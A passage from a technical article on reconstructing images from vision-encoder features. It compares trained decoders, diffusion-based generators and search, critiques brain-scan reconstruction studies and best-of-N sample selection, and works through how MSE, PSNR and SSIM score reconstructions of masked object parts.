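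In one example, a photograph of a red apple was recoloured green or blue, and the decoder reproduced the new colour from the final layer each time. Setting the five largest of that layer's 1,000 values to zero removed the network's top class predictions but changed the reconstruction little. Most of the information about the picture was in the small values for classes to which the network assigned low probabilities.

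Search had produced sharper reconstructions from the same layers, but they lost the colours and positions completely and had much higher pixel error. The two-pixel example shows how a sharper image can have higher error. Search returns one of the matching images, which is the wrong one half the time, so its average error is 12,800, compared with 6,400 for the grey average.

That doesn't explain why search lost the colours when the features contained them. Perhaps the distance that search minimises depends mostly on the large feature values, so a search can stop with a mismatch of a few per cent while the small values, which hold the colour, are still wrong. A decoder can learn from thousands of examples to use these small values. Whatever the cause, a detail missing from a search result may still be present in the features.

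Dosovitskiy and Brox also estimated how much information about the image AlexNet had lost because of its training. They trained the same encoder and decoder again, but let the encoder's weights change too, so that the whole system learned to reproduce images. Its reconstructions from the higher layers were much better than those from the original AlexNet. Those layers could therefore hold more information about the image, but training for classification had left it out or made it hard to recover.

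### Comparing modern encoders

Allakhverdov and colleagues used trained decoders to compare encoders. Their decoder has four transformer blocks, which can combine information from all parts of the image, followed by layers that enlarge the result to full size. They trained it to minimize squared error on 115,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and kept 4,000 for validation. Before decoding, they scaled the features of each grid cell to the same overall length to suppress outliers. This scaling discards some information, so the decoder was not tested on the encoder's full output.

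The main comparison was between SigLIP and SigLIP2, two encoders with the same architecture and size. SigLIP learned only to match images with captions. SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, to keep its features consistent between views of an image, and to predict the features of hidden parts of an image. If SigLIP2's features give better reconstructions, the additional training is the obvious explanation, but the difference could also come from the captions, which were in many languages for SigLIP2 and only in English for SigLIP.

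To score each reconstruction, Allakhverdov and colleagues passed it and the original through a third network, either CLIP or a version of SigLIP2, and measured the cosine similarity between the two outputs. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher at all four image sizes, from 224 to 512 pixels across. In tests on 1,000 images, every p-value was below 0.01, and many were below 10⁻⁶⁰. Such small values mean that the advantage was consistent, but not that it was large. Scoring with a version of SigLIP2 might have biased the scores in SigLIP2's favour, but the result was the same with CLIP.

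Larger input images also gave better reconstructions. The encoder has the same number of features per pixel at every size, but at higher resolution each patch covers less of the scene. A cat's head that fills a tenth of the photograph takes up about 20 patches at 224 pixels and about 100 at 512. The scoring may also account for some of the improvement. The judging networks take images 224 or 256 pixels wide, so larger reconstructions have to be shrunk before scoring, which also shrinks small distortions.

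Allakhverdov and colleagues found similar patterns in other encoders. Encoders trained on visual tasks, such as outlining objects, tended to give better reconstructions than those trained only with captions. Several of the best, including the segmentation network SAM at 1,024 pixels, also used large images, so this wider comparison does not separate the effect of training from that of resolution.

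They mention two limits. If an encoder gives different images the same features, no decoder can reconstruct them all accurately. A decoder may also fail on features unlike those it was trained on, which matters when researchers edit features, for instance to change an image's colours. The study covers only vision transformers, and only the last layer of each.

### Decoders built for image generation

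Since October 2025, much of the work on decoding frozen encoders has come from researchers who want to generate images. Many image generators produce a compressed description of an image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual compressed description with the features of a frozen encoder such as DINOv2, and trained a large decoder to reconstruct images from them. Many researchers had assumed that such features were too abstract for this.

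The main score, Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of two collections of images, and lower is better. The decoder for DINOv2 scored 0.49 and the one for SigLIP2 scored 0.53. A standard autoencoder, whose encoder was trained specifically for reconstruction, scored 0.62. The best score was 0.16, for MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs. Using a larger decoder on the same DINOv2 features also improved the score, from 0.58 with the smallest decoder to 0.49 with the largest.

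FID compares the statistics of whole collections of images, so a good score does not mean that each reconstruction matches its original. If a decoder exchanged the colours of hats between photographs, those statistics might barely change. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) reports that a decoder with 415 million weights, working from the last layer of DINOv2, changed the colour of a hat. The decoder's peak signal-to-noise ratio was 18.09 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 32 brightness levels out of 255.

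The training losses make such errors more likely. Zheng and colleagues combined the absolute difference between pixels with a perceptual loss, which compares images through another network's features, and a discriminator like the one in TCNL. Minimising absolute error leads to the median of the compatible images, whereas minimising squared error leads to the mean. If (40, 200) is three times as common as (200, 40), the best output under absolute error is exactly (40, 200), a sharp edge that gives no indication of the uncertainty. The discriminator also pushes towards sharpness. This is useful in an image generator, but in a test of encoding it hides the blur that would have shown which details the features don't determine. A generative model can even produce a different sharp image each time from the same features.

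Reconstruction quality can depend heavily on which layers are decoded. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reached 18.93 decibels by decoding the last layer of DINOv3-L. They reached 27.03 decibels, with less than a sixth of the squared error, by decoding the sum of the features from the last 23 of its 24 layers, which gives a grid of the same size. A linear probe for object classes did almost equally well on both versions (85.4% and 85.2%). Someone who decoded only the last layer might conclude that DINOv3 discards fine texture, when it had computed the necessary features a few layers earlier.

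SigLIP2 also loses detail with depth. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), decoders trained on 3 million images reached 29.6 decibels from SigLIP2's first layer and 20.9 from its last, while the accuracy of a linear probe rose from 12.8% to 86.3%.

These figures also suggest how much a decoder can inflate a score by memorising images. Lei and colleagues, whose small decoder learned only a few images, reported 28.09 decibels for the last layer of DINOv3-L. Singh and colleagues got 18.93 decibels from the same layer with a decoder for photographs in general, which means about eight times the squared error. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because perceptual losses and discriminators usually reduce pixel accuracy somewhat.

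A decoder can also do badly because it receives only some of the features. Drexlin and colleagues found that giving decoders the four registers as well as the patch features improved reconstructions for both DINOv2 and DINOv3, including on two collections of photographs that the decoders had not trained on. On those two collections, the gains for DINOv3 were 0.40 and 0.19 decibels. These gains are small, but a claim that an encoder "loses" some overall property of a scene, such as its lighting, should be based on a decoder that also received the registers.

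### Choosing between search and a decoder

| | Search | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Choosing a regulariser | Training, usually for each encoder and layer |
| Time per image | 6 to 24 seconds in the studies above | About 5 milliseconds for Dosovitskiy and Brox |
| Training images | None | 115,000 to 3 million in recent comparisons |
| Access to the encoder | Gradients | Features only |
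| Typical failure | Matching features, but wrong colours, positions or content | Blur, or details typical of the training images |

A decoder is usually more practical than search for a test on thousands of annotated photographs. At 24 seconds per image, search would take about 27 hours for 4,000 images, and several starts per image would multiply that. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained their decoder on 4.6 million examples (40 passes through 115,000 images), but after training, each reconstruction takes almost no computation. A decoder also works when gradients are unavailable, as with brain recordings. If the score is mean squared error, a decoder has the further advantage of being trained to minimize it.

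Search is more useful than a trained decoder when the images are unlike anything in the available training data. A decoder trained on everyday scenes may reconstruct a medical scan badly even if the encoder preserved it well. Search doesn't rely on a decoder's training set, although a regulariser that favours smooth patches could still erase fine structures in the scan. Search takes longer, but this may not matter for a small number of images.

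With either method, the researcher can check the reconstruction by running the encoder on it and comparing the result with the target features, which takes little compute. In the two-pixel example, the decoder's grey image has a feature of 0, although the target was 160. A mismatch like this can mean that the image is an average of several possible originals or that the decoder is too weak. For search, a large mismatch means that the program stopped too early or that the regulariser was too strong, and the researcher should fix that before comparing the image with an annotated head.

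## Using a generative model to make the image

In the two-pixel example, a decoder trained on squared error outputs a uniform grey. A generative model, which learns to produce new images like those it trained on, would output (40, 200) or (200, 40). Both have the right feature, but each is the wrong image half the time. With real photographs, the generative model produces a sharp, believable picture by filling in any details the features don't specify.

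### How features steer a generator

Most recent generators are diffusion models. To train one, a program adds random noise to photographs, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, often over dozens of steps. Different starting noise leads to a different picture.

Researchers condition the model by giving it an extra input at every step, such as a caption or a set of features. During training, each noisy photograph is paired with its features, so the network learns which pictures go with which features. A perfectly trained model would sample from the images compatible with the given features, in proportion to how often each occurs in the training set.

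Such a draw is sharp because it is one of the compatible images, not their average, but its pixel error is higher. In the two-pixel example the average error is 12,800, twice the grey image's 6,400. This factor of two holds in general because the draw and the original are independent picks from the same set of images, and the average squared difference between two such picks is twice the average squared distance of one pick from the mean.

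Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, analysed the conflict between realism and accuracy in repairing damaged pictures, where the damaged picture plays the role of the features. They measure realism by how well the best possible judge could tell the outputs from real photographs. They prove that near the limit of what any method can achieve, greater realism means lower accuracy, however accuracy is measured. Perfect realism never requires more than doubling the squared error, a loss of 3 decibels. The increase is often smaller. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that random draws can usually be made more accurate without becoming less realistic. The two-pixel case is an exception because its feature contains no information about which side is darker.

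Blau and Michaeli also point out that a method could be perfectly realistic by returning unrelated photographs at random.

### FeatInv: a diffusion model steered by a classifier's features

In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained generators for three image classifiers: ResNet50 (an older convolutional network), ConvNeXt (a newer one) and SwinV2 (a transformer). They wanted natural-looking images with the same features as the original image, rather than exact copies of it.

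The image generator is MiniSD, a diffusion model that generates images 256 pixels wide from captions. Its weights stay fixed, and ControlNet adds a trainable copy of some of its blocks. The copy receives the features, and its outputs are added to those of the original blocks. The connecting layers' weights start at zero, so the features have no influence at first and gain it during training. Every image has the same caption, "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image", so the caption provides no information about the content.

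ResNet50's features form a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, taken from the last layer before the network averages over the grid. The program enlarges this grid to 32 by 32 to match the diffusion model's internal grid, and a small convolutional network reduces the 2,048 numbers in each cell to 320. Training for each encoder took three passes through ImageNet, or about two days on two graphics processors.

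To check the results, Neukirch and colleagues generated 10,000 images, from ten validation photographs in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ran the encoder on them. They computed the cosine similarity between the intended and obtained features in each grid cell and took the median. They also recorded how often the classifier gave the same top answer for the original and generated images. In a second version, they gave the generator only "pooled" features, averaged over the whole grid. As a baseline, they had MiniSD generate images from class names alone and tested whether the classifiers recognised the class.

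| Encoder | Cosine similarity | Same top class | Same top class, pooled features | Class recognised, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 22% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 18% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 23% | 72% |

The last column suggests that the class check is weak. A generic picture of the right kind of animal passes it about as often as a reconstruction does, and slightly more often with ResNet50. Neukirch and colleagues also tested each set of images on the other two classifiers. ResNet50 kept its top answer for 77% of the images made from SwinV2's features, compared with 63% of those made from its own. They take this transfer between classifiers as a sign of robustness. It does suggest that the images don't depend on the quirks of one network, but it also suggests that the check mostly measures how recognisable the object is.

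Cosine similarity is a stricter measure, and 0.40 is far from a match. Shu's search reached 0.958 on a smaller ResNet with images that looked nothing like the originals, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. Some of the 0.40 must come from the class alone, so the similarity between two different photographs of the same class would be a useful baseline.

The pooled version shows that a generator can also omit information that the features contain. These classifiers compute their answer from the pooled features, so those features determine the top class. Yet only about a fifth of the generated images kept that class. Someone who judged the features by these images would wrongly conclude that the features barely encode the class, when in fact the generator failed to reproduce it.

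By eye, the images from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely match the originals in content, layout and colour. Those from ResNet50 usually have the right layout but less accurate colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues also tried the ConvNeXt generator on artworks, and it kept the content but changed the style more than it did with photographs. The images can't show whether ConvNeXt had lost the style or the generator, which was trained on features of ImageNet photographs, had replaced it.

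### Mapping concepts into a generator that already exists

*Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers called a latent vector into an image in one pass. The paper's system, VisCoIN, learns 64 or 256 "concepts" from the hidden layers of a fixed classifier, without anyone labeling them in advance. Each concept is a small map of activity. Another trainable layer, the concept translator, converts these maps into a latent vector for a fixed GAN already trained to generate images of faces, birds or cars.

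The training loss compares the generated image with the photograph by pixels, by a perceptual distance, and by whether the classifier gives both the same answer. It also penalises latent vectors far from the GAN's average one. This penalty keeps the images realistic but pulls every reconstruction towards a typical face or bird.

On bird photographs, VisCoIN had a mean squared error of 0.161, compared with 0.113 for FLINT, an earlier system with an ordinary decoder trained only on pixels. Its Fréchet inception distance was much better, at 15.85 compared with 53.16. On faces and cars, VisCoIN's squared error was also higher, at 1.4 to 1.8 times FLINT's, and its images were again far more realistic. The difference is not purely an effect of the generator, because the two systems learn different concepts, but it is in the direction Blau and Michaeli's theory predicts.

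Researchers can turn up one concept and see how the picture changes. Turning up one concept in the face model made the eyes squint more and also increased the beard. The concept may encode both features, or it may encode only one, with the GAN adding the other because the two occur together in its training photographs.

### What happened with brain scans

The strongest evidence of what a generator can fill in comes from attempts to use brain scans to reconstruct what people see. A translator predicts image features from brain activity, and a generator turns those features into a picture. Brain activity plays the same role here as an encoder's features do in a network test. The main example in *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) is a case study led by Shirakawa. It re-examined two diffusion-based methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, which had produced strikingly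 realistic pictures from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD).

The team also ran both methods on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test photographs belong to categories absent from the training set, and performance dropped sharply. They then mapped the caption features of the NSD pictures and found only about 40 clusters, each describable by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test pictures largely shared these clusters, and many test pictures closely resembled a training picture even in layout. A translator could therefore succeed on NSD by selecting the right topic, from which the generator could produce a typical picture.

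If the translator does more than choose a topic, the features it predicts should identify one particular picture. The team compared each set of predicted features with the true features of the test picture and of 8,859 training pictures. For CLIP features, which both diffusion methods use, the test picture was almost never the closest match among the 8,860. Features from the middle layers of VGG19, predicted from the same scans for an older method called iCNN, did moderately well. The scans therefore contained more detail than the predicted CLIP features captured.

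The team also removed one cluster of pictures at a time, such as all the skiing pictures, from the training data and tested the translator on that cluster. Its predictions shifted to other clusters, and the share assigned to the correct one was often 0%. But the score for pairwise identification, where the prediction only has to be closer to the true picture than to one other picture, often stayed above the chance level of 50%. A published pairwise score could therefore look good even if the translator failed to identify the topic.

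StableDiffusionReconstruction also generated five images for each scan and kept the one most like the photograph the person had seen. It still obtained convincing examples after shuffling the brain activity so that the scans no longer matched the photographs. With 40 equally common topics, five independent guesses would include the right one for about one picture in eight, which would provide enough matches to fill a figure.

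Finally, they gave each generator the photograph's true features instead of features decoded from brain activity. This "recovery check" shows the best that a method could do with a perfect translator. The diffusion methods produced pictures that had the right subject but did not look like the original, while iCNN, which searches for an image with matching VGG19 features, came close. In Brain-Diffuser, the autoencoder features gave a good likeness, but the CLIP features made the picture less like the original.

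The translator's narrowness has a simple mathematical source. With ridge regression, a common form of linear regression, the predicted features for a new scan are

*ŷ* = *m*₁*y*₁ + *m*₂*y*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*y*ₙ,

where *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the features of the training pictures and the new scan determines only the weights *m*. Whatever the person saw, the prediction is a mixture of training pictures. Shirakawa's team called this output dimension collapse. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, show that a shortage of data is enough to cause it, even without clusters. With 1,200 training pictures and about a million features, the best possible mixture already accounted for 70% of the actual prediction error on natural photographs.

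The case study covers only two diffusion methods and one person from each dataset. Its comparison with iCNN is also not neutral, because iCNN comes from Kamitani's own laboratory. However, the results from the shuffled scans and the held-out clusters do not depend on iCNN, and they are stronger evidence against the diffusion methods.

### Keeping the best sample

Choosing among generated images by comparing them with the original can make the features seem to contain information they lack. Suppose a researcher generates five images from the two-pixel feature and keeps the one closest to the original. All five are wrong only one time in 32, so the average error falls from 12,800 to 800. A decoder given only the feature cannot get the average error below 6,400. The extra accuracy comes from using the original to choose the image.

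Kamitani and Shirakawa express the same problem as a likelihood ratio, the probability of a convincing image when the output reflects the target, divided by its probability when the output does not. In one of their illustrations, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.02, so a convincing image multiplies the odds of a genuine reconstruction by 45. If researchers keep the best of 20 independent attempts, the second probability rises to about 0.33 and the ratio drops to 2.7. Realism alone is even weaker evidence, because with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, a realistic image multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

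Published work gives reason to take this seriously. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reran the released code of a widely reported study on reconstructing imagined pictures. The study's main figures showed images from one participant, and the other participants' images in the supplement were noticeably worse. Target pictures missing from the paper also gave poorer results. The output varied from run to run, and repeated attempts did not consistently match the published examples. This doesn't prove that anyone chose the best runs. The critics are again not neutral, because the study they reran extended a method from their own laboratory.

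*MIRAGE*, a more recent system for reconstructing imagined pictures, discloses how its examples were selected. It generates ten reconstructions for each item, and the caption of its comparison figure states that the figure shows those with the highest scores. The same rule applies to every method in the figure, which makes the comparison fairer, but the reader still sees only each method's best results.

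### What carries over to network features

Several of these difficulties come from the brain data. Scans are noisy, and in the data that Otsuka and colleagues used, the variation between repeated viewings was about five times the signal on their measure. An encoder always computes the same features given the same image. A researcher can also run it on a million photographs and so avoid the shortage of data that forces a translator to mix a few training pictures.

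Training data must be varied as well as plentiful. In simulations, Shirakawa's team kept the amount of training data large and changed only the number of clusters. The translator never identified a new cluster when trained on few, but it did as well on new clusters as on familiar ones when trained on enough. FeatInv's main test uses the same 1,000 classes for training and validation, so it can't show how the generator would handle an unfamiliar kind of object. MiniSD may also have been trained on some of the test photographs, since such models learn from captioned pictures taken from the web.

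In brain research, the recovery check tests the generator separately from the translator. A network test has no translator, because its input is always the true features, so the whole test is a recovery check. As with any decoder, a detail missing from the picture may still be in the features. In FeatInv's pooled version, for example, the features still contained the class even though the picture did not show it.

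The generator fills in missing detail here just as it does in other settings, because filling in depends only on what the features lack, not on why they lack it. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of work on imagined pictures, describes the extreme case, in which the output approaches the generator's typical picture for the inferred class as the signal weakens, yet stays just as realistic. If an encoder kept only "tabby cat, facing left", the generator would still produce a fine picture of a tabby's head, and that picture could score highly for content. To find out how much of the picture comes from the generator, the researcher has to run it with the wrong features or with none.

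### When a generator is the better choice

Generators also have advantages over a squared-error decoder. Their images can have the right features, which the grey average in the two-pixel example does not. A blurred head from a squared-error decoder may also be unlike the images the encoder was trained on, which makes it hard to check by running the encoder on it or to score with a detector trained on photographs.

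Several draws also contain more information than one average. If half the draws show a cat facing left and half show it facing right, the features do not determine the direction, but each draw is still a whole cat. The squared-error decoder would produce one blurred image, and a viewer could not tell whether the direction or the shape of the head was uncertain. A researcher who wants the blurred image can average the draws. With a perfect generator, the average of ten draws has only 10% more squared error than the best possible decoder, or 7,040 instead of 6,400 in the two-pixel case.

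Comparing several images generated from the same features is useful for the same reason as comparing searches from several starting points, and it has a similar limit. If every image has whiskers, the features may encode them, or the generative model may add them because nearly all cats have whiskers.

FeatInv uses repeated draws in another way, to measure how weakening one component of the features changes the image. Neukirch and colleagues reduce the component to a quarter of its strength, generate one image from the original features and one from the altered features with the same starting noise, and subtract one from the other. They take the median difference over five such pairs. For an indigo bunting, weakening one component mainly changed the bird's head and breast. The shared noise removes much of the random variation, so the remaining differences are probably caused by the change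 in the features, although how they look still depends on the generator.

### Reporting rules

Researchers should fix the sampling procedure before looking at the test images. It includes the caption, the number of steps, the random seeds and the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the caption steers the picture. Neukirch and colleagues chose the guidance scale that gave the most realistic collection of images, 1.75 for full features and 8 for pooled ones. With the full features, higher values exaggerated the colours and distorted the shapes. Researchers who tune such a setting should use separate photographs and say what they were trying to improve.

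Every test photograph should get the same number of draws, for example five or ten. The report should give the average score over all the draws and how much the scores vary. The best draw's score measures something different from the average, and a report that includes it should also state the number of draws.

Researchers should choose the pictures in a figure by a rule set in advance, such as showing the first draw for each of 20 randomly chosen photographs. In their reanalysis, Shirakawa and colleagues ran the algorithm only once for each item, except when studying variation between runs. If researchers instead select from several draws, Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend applying the same selection to the negative control. In a network test where the reconstruction is the best of five draws, researchers would also draw five images from another photograph's features and print the one most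 like the target next to the reconstruction.

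## Scoring pixels: mean squared error and structural similarity

A researcher needs a measure of similarity to pick the draw most like the target, or to report how close a decoder came to it. Wang and Zhu scored their reconstructed parts with two common measures, mean squared error (MSE) and structural similarity (SSIM), which both compare two images using a fixed formula. When the target is a part cut out on an empty background, a picture can score well on both even if it shows nothing inside the part's outline.

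### Mean squared error and its decibel form

For a target *x* and a reconstruction *y* with *N* pixel values each,

MSE = (1/*N*) · Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

The result depends on the pixel scale. An MSE of 54.82 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 becomes 0.00084 if the same pixels run from 0 to 1, so the number means little without its scale. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) removes this dependence:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(*L*² / MSE),

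where *L* is the width of the scale, here 255. An MSE of 54.82 is then 30.7 decibels, and an MSE of 222.67 is 24.7 decibels. Each tenfold drop in MSE adds 10 decibels.

For images on the same scale, PSNR adds no information to MSE, as Wang and Bovik (2009) point out in *Mean Squared Error*. But the two can rank methods differently when averaged over several images. Suppose one decoder has an MSE of 10 on one photograph and 1,000 on another, and a second decoder has 400 on both. The second has the better average MSE (400 against 505), but the first has the better average PSNR (28.1 decibels against 22.1).

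MSE also does not depend on how pixels relate to their neighbours. Wang and Bovik note that shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves the MSE unchanged, even though it makes the pictures unrecognisable. An error in the cat's eye counts as much as an equal error in the sofa.

### Structural similarity in one window

SSIM comes from Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, who wanted to predict how people rate the quality of damaged photographs. (This is Zhou Wang, not the Wang of the TCNL study.) A program slides a small window over both images and makes three comparisons at each position:

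- brightness: *l* = (2*μ*ₓ*μ*ᵧ + *C*₁) / (*μ*ₓ² + *μ*ᵧ² + *C*₁)
- contrast: *c* = (2*σ*ₓ*σ*ᵧ + *C*₂) / (*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ² + *C*₂)
- pattern: *s* = (*σ*ₓᵧ + *C*₃) / (*σ*ₓ*σ*ᵧ + *C*₃)

Here *μ* is the mean of the pixels in the window and *σ* is their standard deviation. The covariance *σ*ₓᵧ is positive if the two images tend to be bright in the same places and negative if one tends to be bright where the other is dark. The score for the window is the product *l* · *c* · *s*, and the score for the image is the average over all windows. Scores can range from just above −1 to 1.

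The constants prevent division by numbers close to zero. On the 0 to 255 scale, *C*₁ = (0.01 × 255)² = 6.5, *C*₂ = (0.03 × 255)² = 58.5, and *C*₃ is half of *C*₂. With this choice the contrast and pattern terms combine into one fraction:

*c* · *s* = (2*σ*ₓᵧ + *C*₂) / (*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ² + *C*₂).

The original window is 11 by 11 pixels, with Gaussian weights that make the centre count most. Wang and colleagues call their constants "somewhat arbitrary", but found that SSIM's performance in their experiments hardly depended on them.

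A window of four equally weighted pixels is small enough to compute by hand. Let the target be a striped patch of fur with the values 80, 160, 80, 160, and the reconstruction 90, 130, 90, 130. The means are 120 and 110, the standard deviations 40 and 20, and the covariance 800. Then

- brightness = (2 × 120 × 110 + 6.5) / (120² + 110² + 6.5) = 0.996
- contrast = (2 × 40 × 20 + 58.5) / (40² + 20² + 58.5) = 0.806
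- pattern = (800 + 29.3) / (40 × 20 + 29.3) = 1

The product is 0.80. The stripes are in the right places, so the pattern term is perfect, and nearly all the loss comes from their reduced contrast. The MSE for the same window is 500, because the pixel errors are 10 and 30 levels.

### A part on a blank background

Suppose a cat's head covers 10% of a black frame. The head's grey values have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 40, and every window inside the head has roughly the same statistics. The calculation below leaves out windows that cross the edge of the head.

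A decoder that outputs a black frame makes no error on the background. Inside the head its average squared error is 120² + 40² = 16,000, so the MSE for the whole frame is 1,600. SSIM is 1 in every background window and almost 0 in the head, so its average over the frame is 0.90.

Now suppose the decoder outputs a flat grey patch with the right outline and mean brightness. The squared error inside the head is 40² = 1,600, and the MSE for the frame is 160. In each window of the head, the brightness term is 1, but the combined contrast and pattern term is 58.5 / (1,600 + 58.5) = 0.04. SSIM for the frame is again about 0.90.

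Neither the empty frame nor the silhouette shows eyes, a nose or any fur. Their SSIM scores are nearly the same. Their MSE scores differ more, but the silhouette's MSE corresponds to 26.1 decibels, well above the 18.93 that Singh and colleagues reported for whole photographs reconstructed from the last layer of DINOv3-L.

Counting the windows that cross the head's edge changes these figures slightly. If the frame is 224 pixels wide and the head is square, about 6% of the windows cross that edge. SSIM then falls to roughly 0.88 for the black frame and rises to roughly 0.91 for the grey patch, whose outline matches the target's.

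A black background also makes SSIM very sensitive to faint errors. *Understanding SSIM* (Nilsson and Akenine-Möller, 2020) compares a black image with one that is 2 levels brighter, a difference that is hard to see. The brightness term for this pair is 6.5 / (2² + 6.5) = 0.62. If a decoder drew the cat's head perfectly but left the background 2 levels too bright, the image would have an MSE of only 3.6 but an SSIM of 0.66, lower than the 0.90 for a frame with no head at all. On a white background, the same error would barely change SSIM.

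### Scoring inside the mask

The annotator's mask shows which pixels belong to the head, so the researcher can leave the background out of the score. MSE is then the average squared error over the pixel values inside the mask. The black frame scores 16,000 and the grey patch 1,600. The grey patch's score in decibels falls from 26.1 to 16.1.

For SSIM, the researcher keeps the map of window scores and averages only the part that lies on the head. Wang and colleagues suggested weighting regions of the map in this way, and software such as the Python toolkit scikit-image (in *skimage.metrics*) can return the full map. The grey patch now scores 0.04 and the black frame almost exactly 0. *Advancing Digital Twin Generation Through a Novel Simulation Framework and Quantitative Benchmarking* (Rubinstein, Donaty and Engel, 2026) also uses a weighted SSIM to compare rendered 3D objects on solid backgrounds,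 because the standard version counts the background as heavily as the object.

The researcher must also decide how to handle windows that cross the mask's edge. *Extended object reconstruction in adaptive-optics imaging* (2012) computes SSIM only for windows whose pixels all lie on the object or on background close to it. This works for claims about the whole part, including its outline. Windows entirely inside the mask are better for claims about internal detail, because a correct outline can't raise their scores. But an 11-pixel window doesn't fit inside a leg 10 pixels wide, so thin parts need a smaller window.

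Masked scores don't count anything the decoder draws outside the mask. A decoder that covered the whole frame with fur might score fairly well inside every head. If the decoder's task is to draw only the head, the researcher should also report the error outside the mask or how well the outline of the drawn head overlaps that of the real one.

### Blank and average-part baselines

Even inside the mask, a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The grey patch has an SSIM of 0.04 against a head whose windows have a standard deviation of 40. Against a smooth black cat with a standard deviation of 5, a flat patch of the right brightness would have an SSIM of 58.5 / (25 + 58.5) = 0.70 and an MSE of only 25. The second patch would score far better, though it is just as featureless as the first.

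Researchers can compare a reconstruction's score with two simple baselines. The blank baseline is the score of an empty frame. The average-part baseline is the score of a typical head, made without the features of the test photograph. To make this head, researchers can scale the training heads to a common size, average them, and fit the result into the outline of the test head. The grey patch is a cruder version, with the same brightness everywhere. Both the averaged head and the grey patch have the correct outline, so a reconstruction usually has to get some internal detail right to beat them. If the claim includes the head's position, researchers can instead average the training heads in their original positions in the frame. This produces a faint smudge, which is easier to beat.

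The share of the baseline error that a reconstruction removes is

1 − MSE(reconstruction) / MSE(baseline).

If the average-part baseline has an MSE of 160 and the reconstruction has an MSE of 40, the reconstruction removes 75% of the baseline's error. The same reconstruction removes 97.5% of the error if the baseline is instead the blank frame, which has an MSE of 1,600, so the baseline has to be reported along with the share of error removed. This share doesn't depend on the pixel scale or, if both pictures have a perfect background, on the size of the head. Inside the mask, the average-part baseline has an error of 1,600 and the reconstruction has an error of 400, so the share is still 75%. A negative share means the reconstruction is worse than the baseline.

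For a whole test set, it is safer to add up the errors over all the photographs before dividing. Otherwise, a few smooth heads with tiny baseline errors can dominate an average of the per-photograph ratios.

Using a separate average image for each class as the baseline makes the test stricter. If a decoder's reconstructions of cat heads score better than the average mammal head but not better than the average cat head, the features may encode little more than the fact that the animal is a cat.

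### Where the two scores disagree

The striped window shows how MSE and SSIM treat different kinds of error. The target is again 80, 160, 80, 160.

| Reconstruction | Pixels | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too bright by 30 | 110, 190, 110, 190 | 900 | 0.98 |
| Half the contrast | 100, 140, 100, 140 | 400 | 0.81 |
| Noise of 30 levels | 110, 190, 50, 130 | 900 | 0.78 |
| Flat grey | 120, 120, 120, 120 | 1,600 | 0.04 |
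| Stripes shifted by one pixel | 160, 80, 160, 80 | 6,400 | −0.96 |

A uniform change in brightness and random noise have the same MSE here, but SSIM penalises the noise much more. Wang and colleagues found the same with a photograph of a boat, which they distorted in five ways while keeping the MSE at 210. SSIM was 0.99 for the brightened version, 0.71 for a blurred one and 0.69 for a heavily compressed one. Because SSIM penalises brightness changes so little, it suits a claim about the pattern of a cat's fur but not one about whether the cat is dark or pale.

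Blur matters more for this test because decoders trained on squared error produce a lot of it. In the earlier two-pixel example, the grey average has half the MSE of a random choice between (40, 200) and (200, 40). The two strategies score almost the same on SSIM. The grey image scores 0.01, while the random choice scores 1 half the time and −0.99 the other half, averaging about 0.00.

Both scores handle small shifts badly. Wang and Bovik moved a portrait of Einstein slightly to the right. It looked almost the same, but its MSE was 871 and its SSIM was 0.40. A clearly blurred version scored better on both, with an MSE of 308 and an SSIM of 0.64. They acknowledge this drawback of SSIM and describe a variant, complex wavelet SSIM, which compares the responses of small wave-shaped filters and tolerates slight shifts. It gave the shifted portrait 0.93 and the blurred one 0.60.

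Small misalignments worsen pixel scores most for fine texture, because a shift of one pixel can swap light and dark stripes. If the features encode that the fur is striped but not exactly where each stripe lies, a decoder that draws realistic stripes may score worse than one that draws flat grey. A bad pixel score for fur is therefore weak evidence that the features lack the texture. Trying shifts of a few pixels in each direction and keeping the best score partly fixes this, as long as the baselines are scored the same way.

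### How software settings change SSIM

MSE has no settings apart from the pixel scale, but SSIM has many. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) calls SSIM a "bendable ruler" because public versions differ in their windows, their treatment of borders, and whether they shrink large images first. In *Problems using SSIM for image quality comparisons*, Lomont (2023) ran one blurred photograph through several programs. The original code gave 0.694, and an independent version linked from the original authors' website gave 0.892. That gap is more than three times the one between the two TCNL runs for the head, which scored 0.96 and 0.90.

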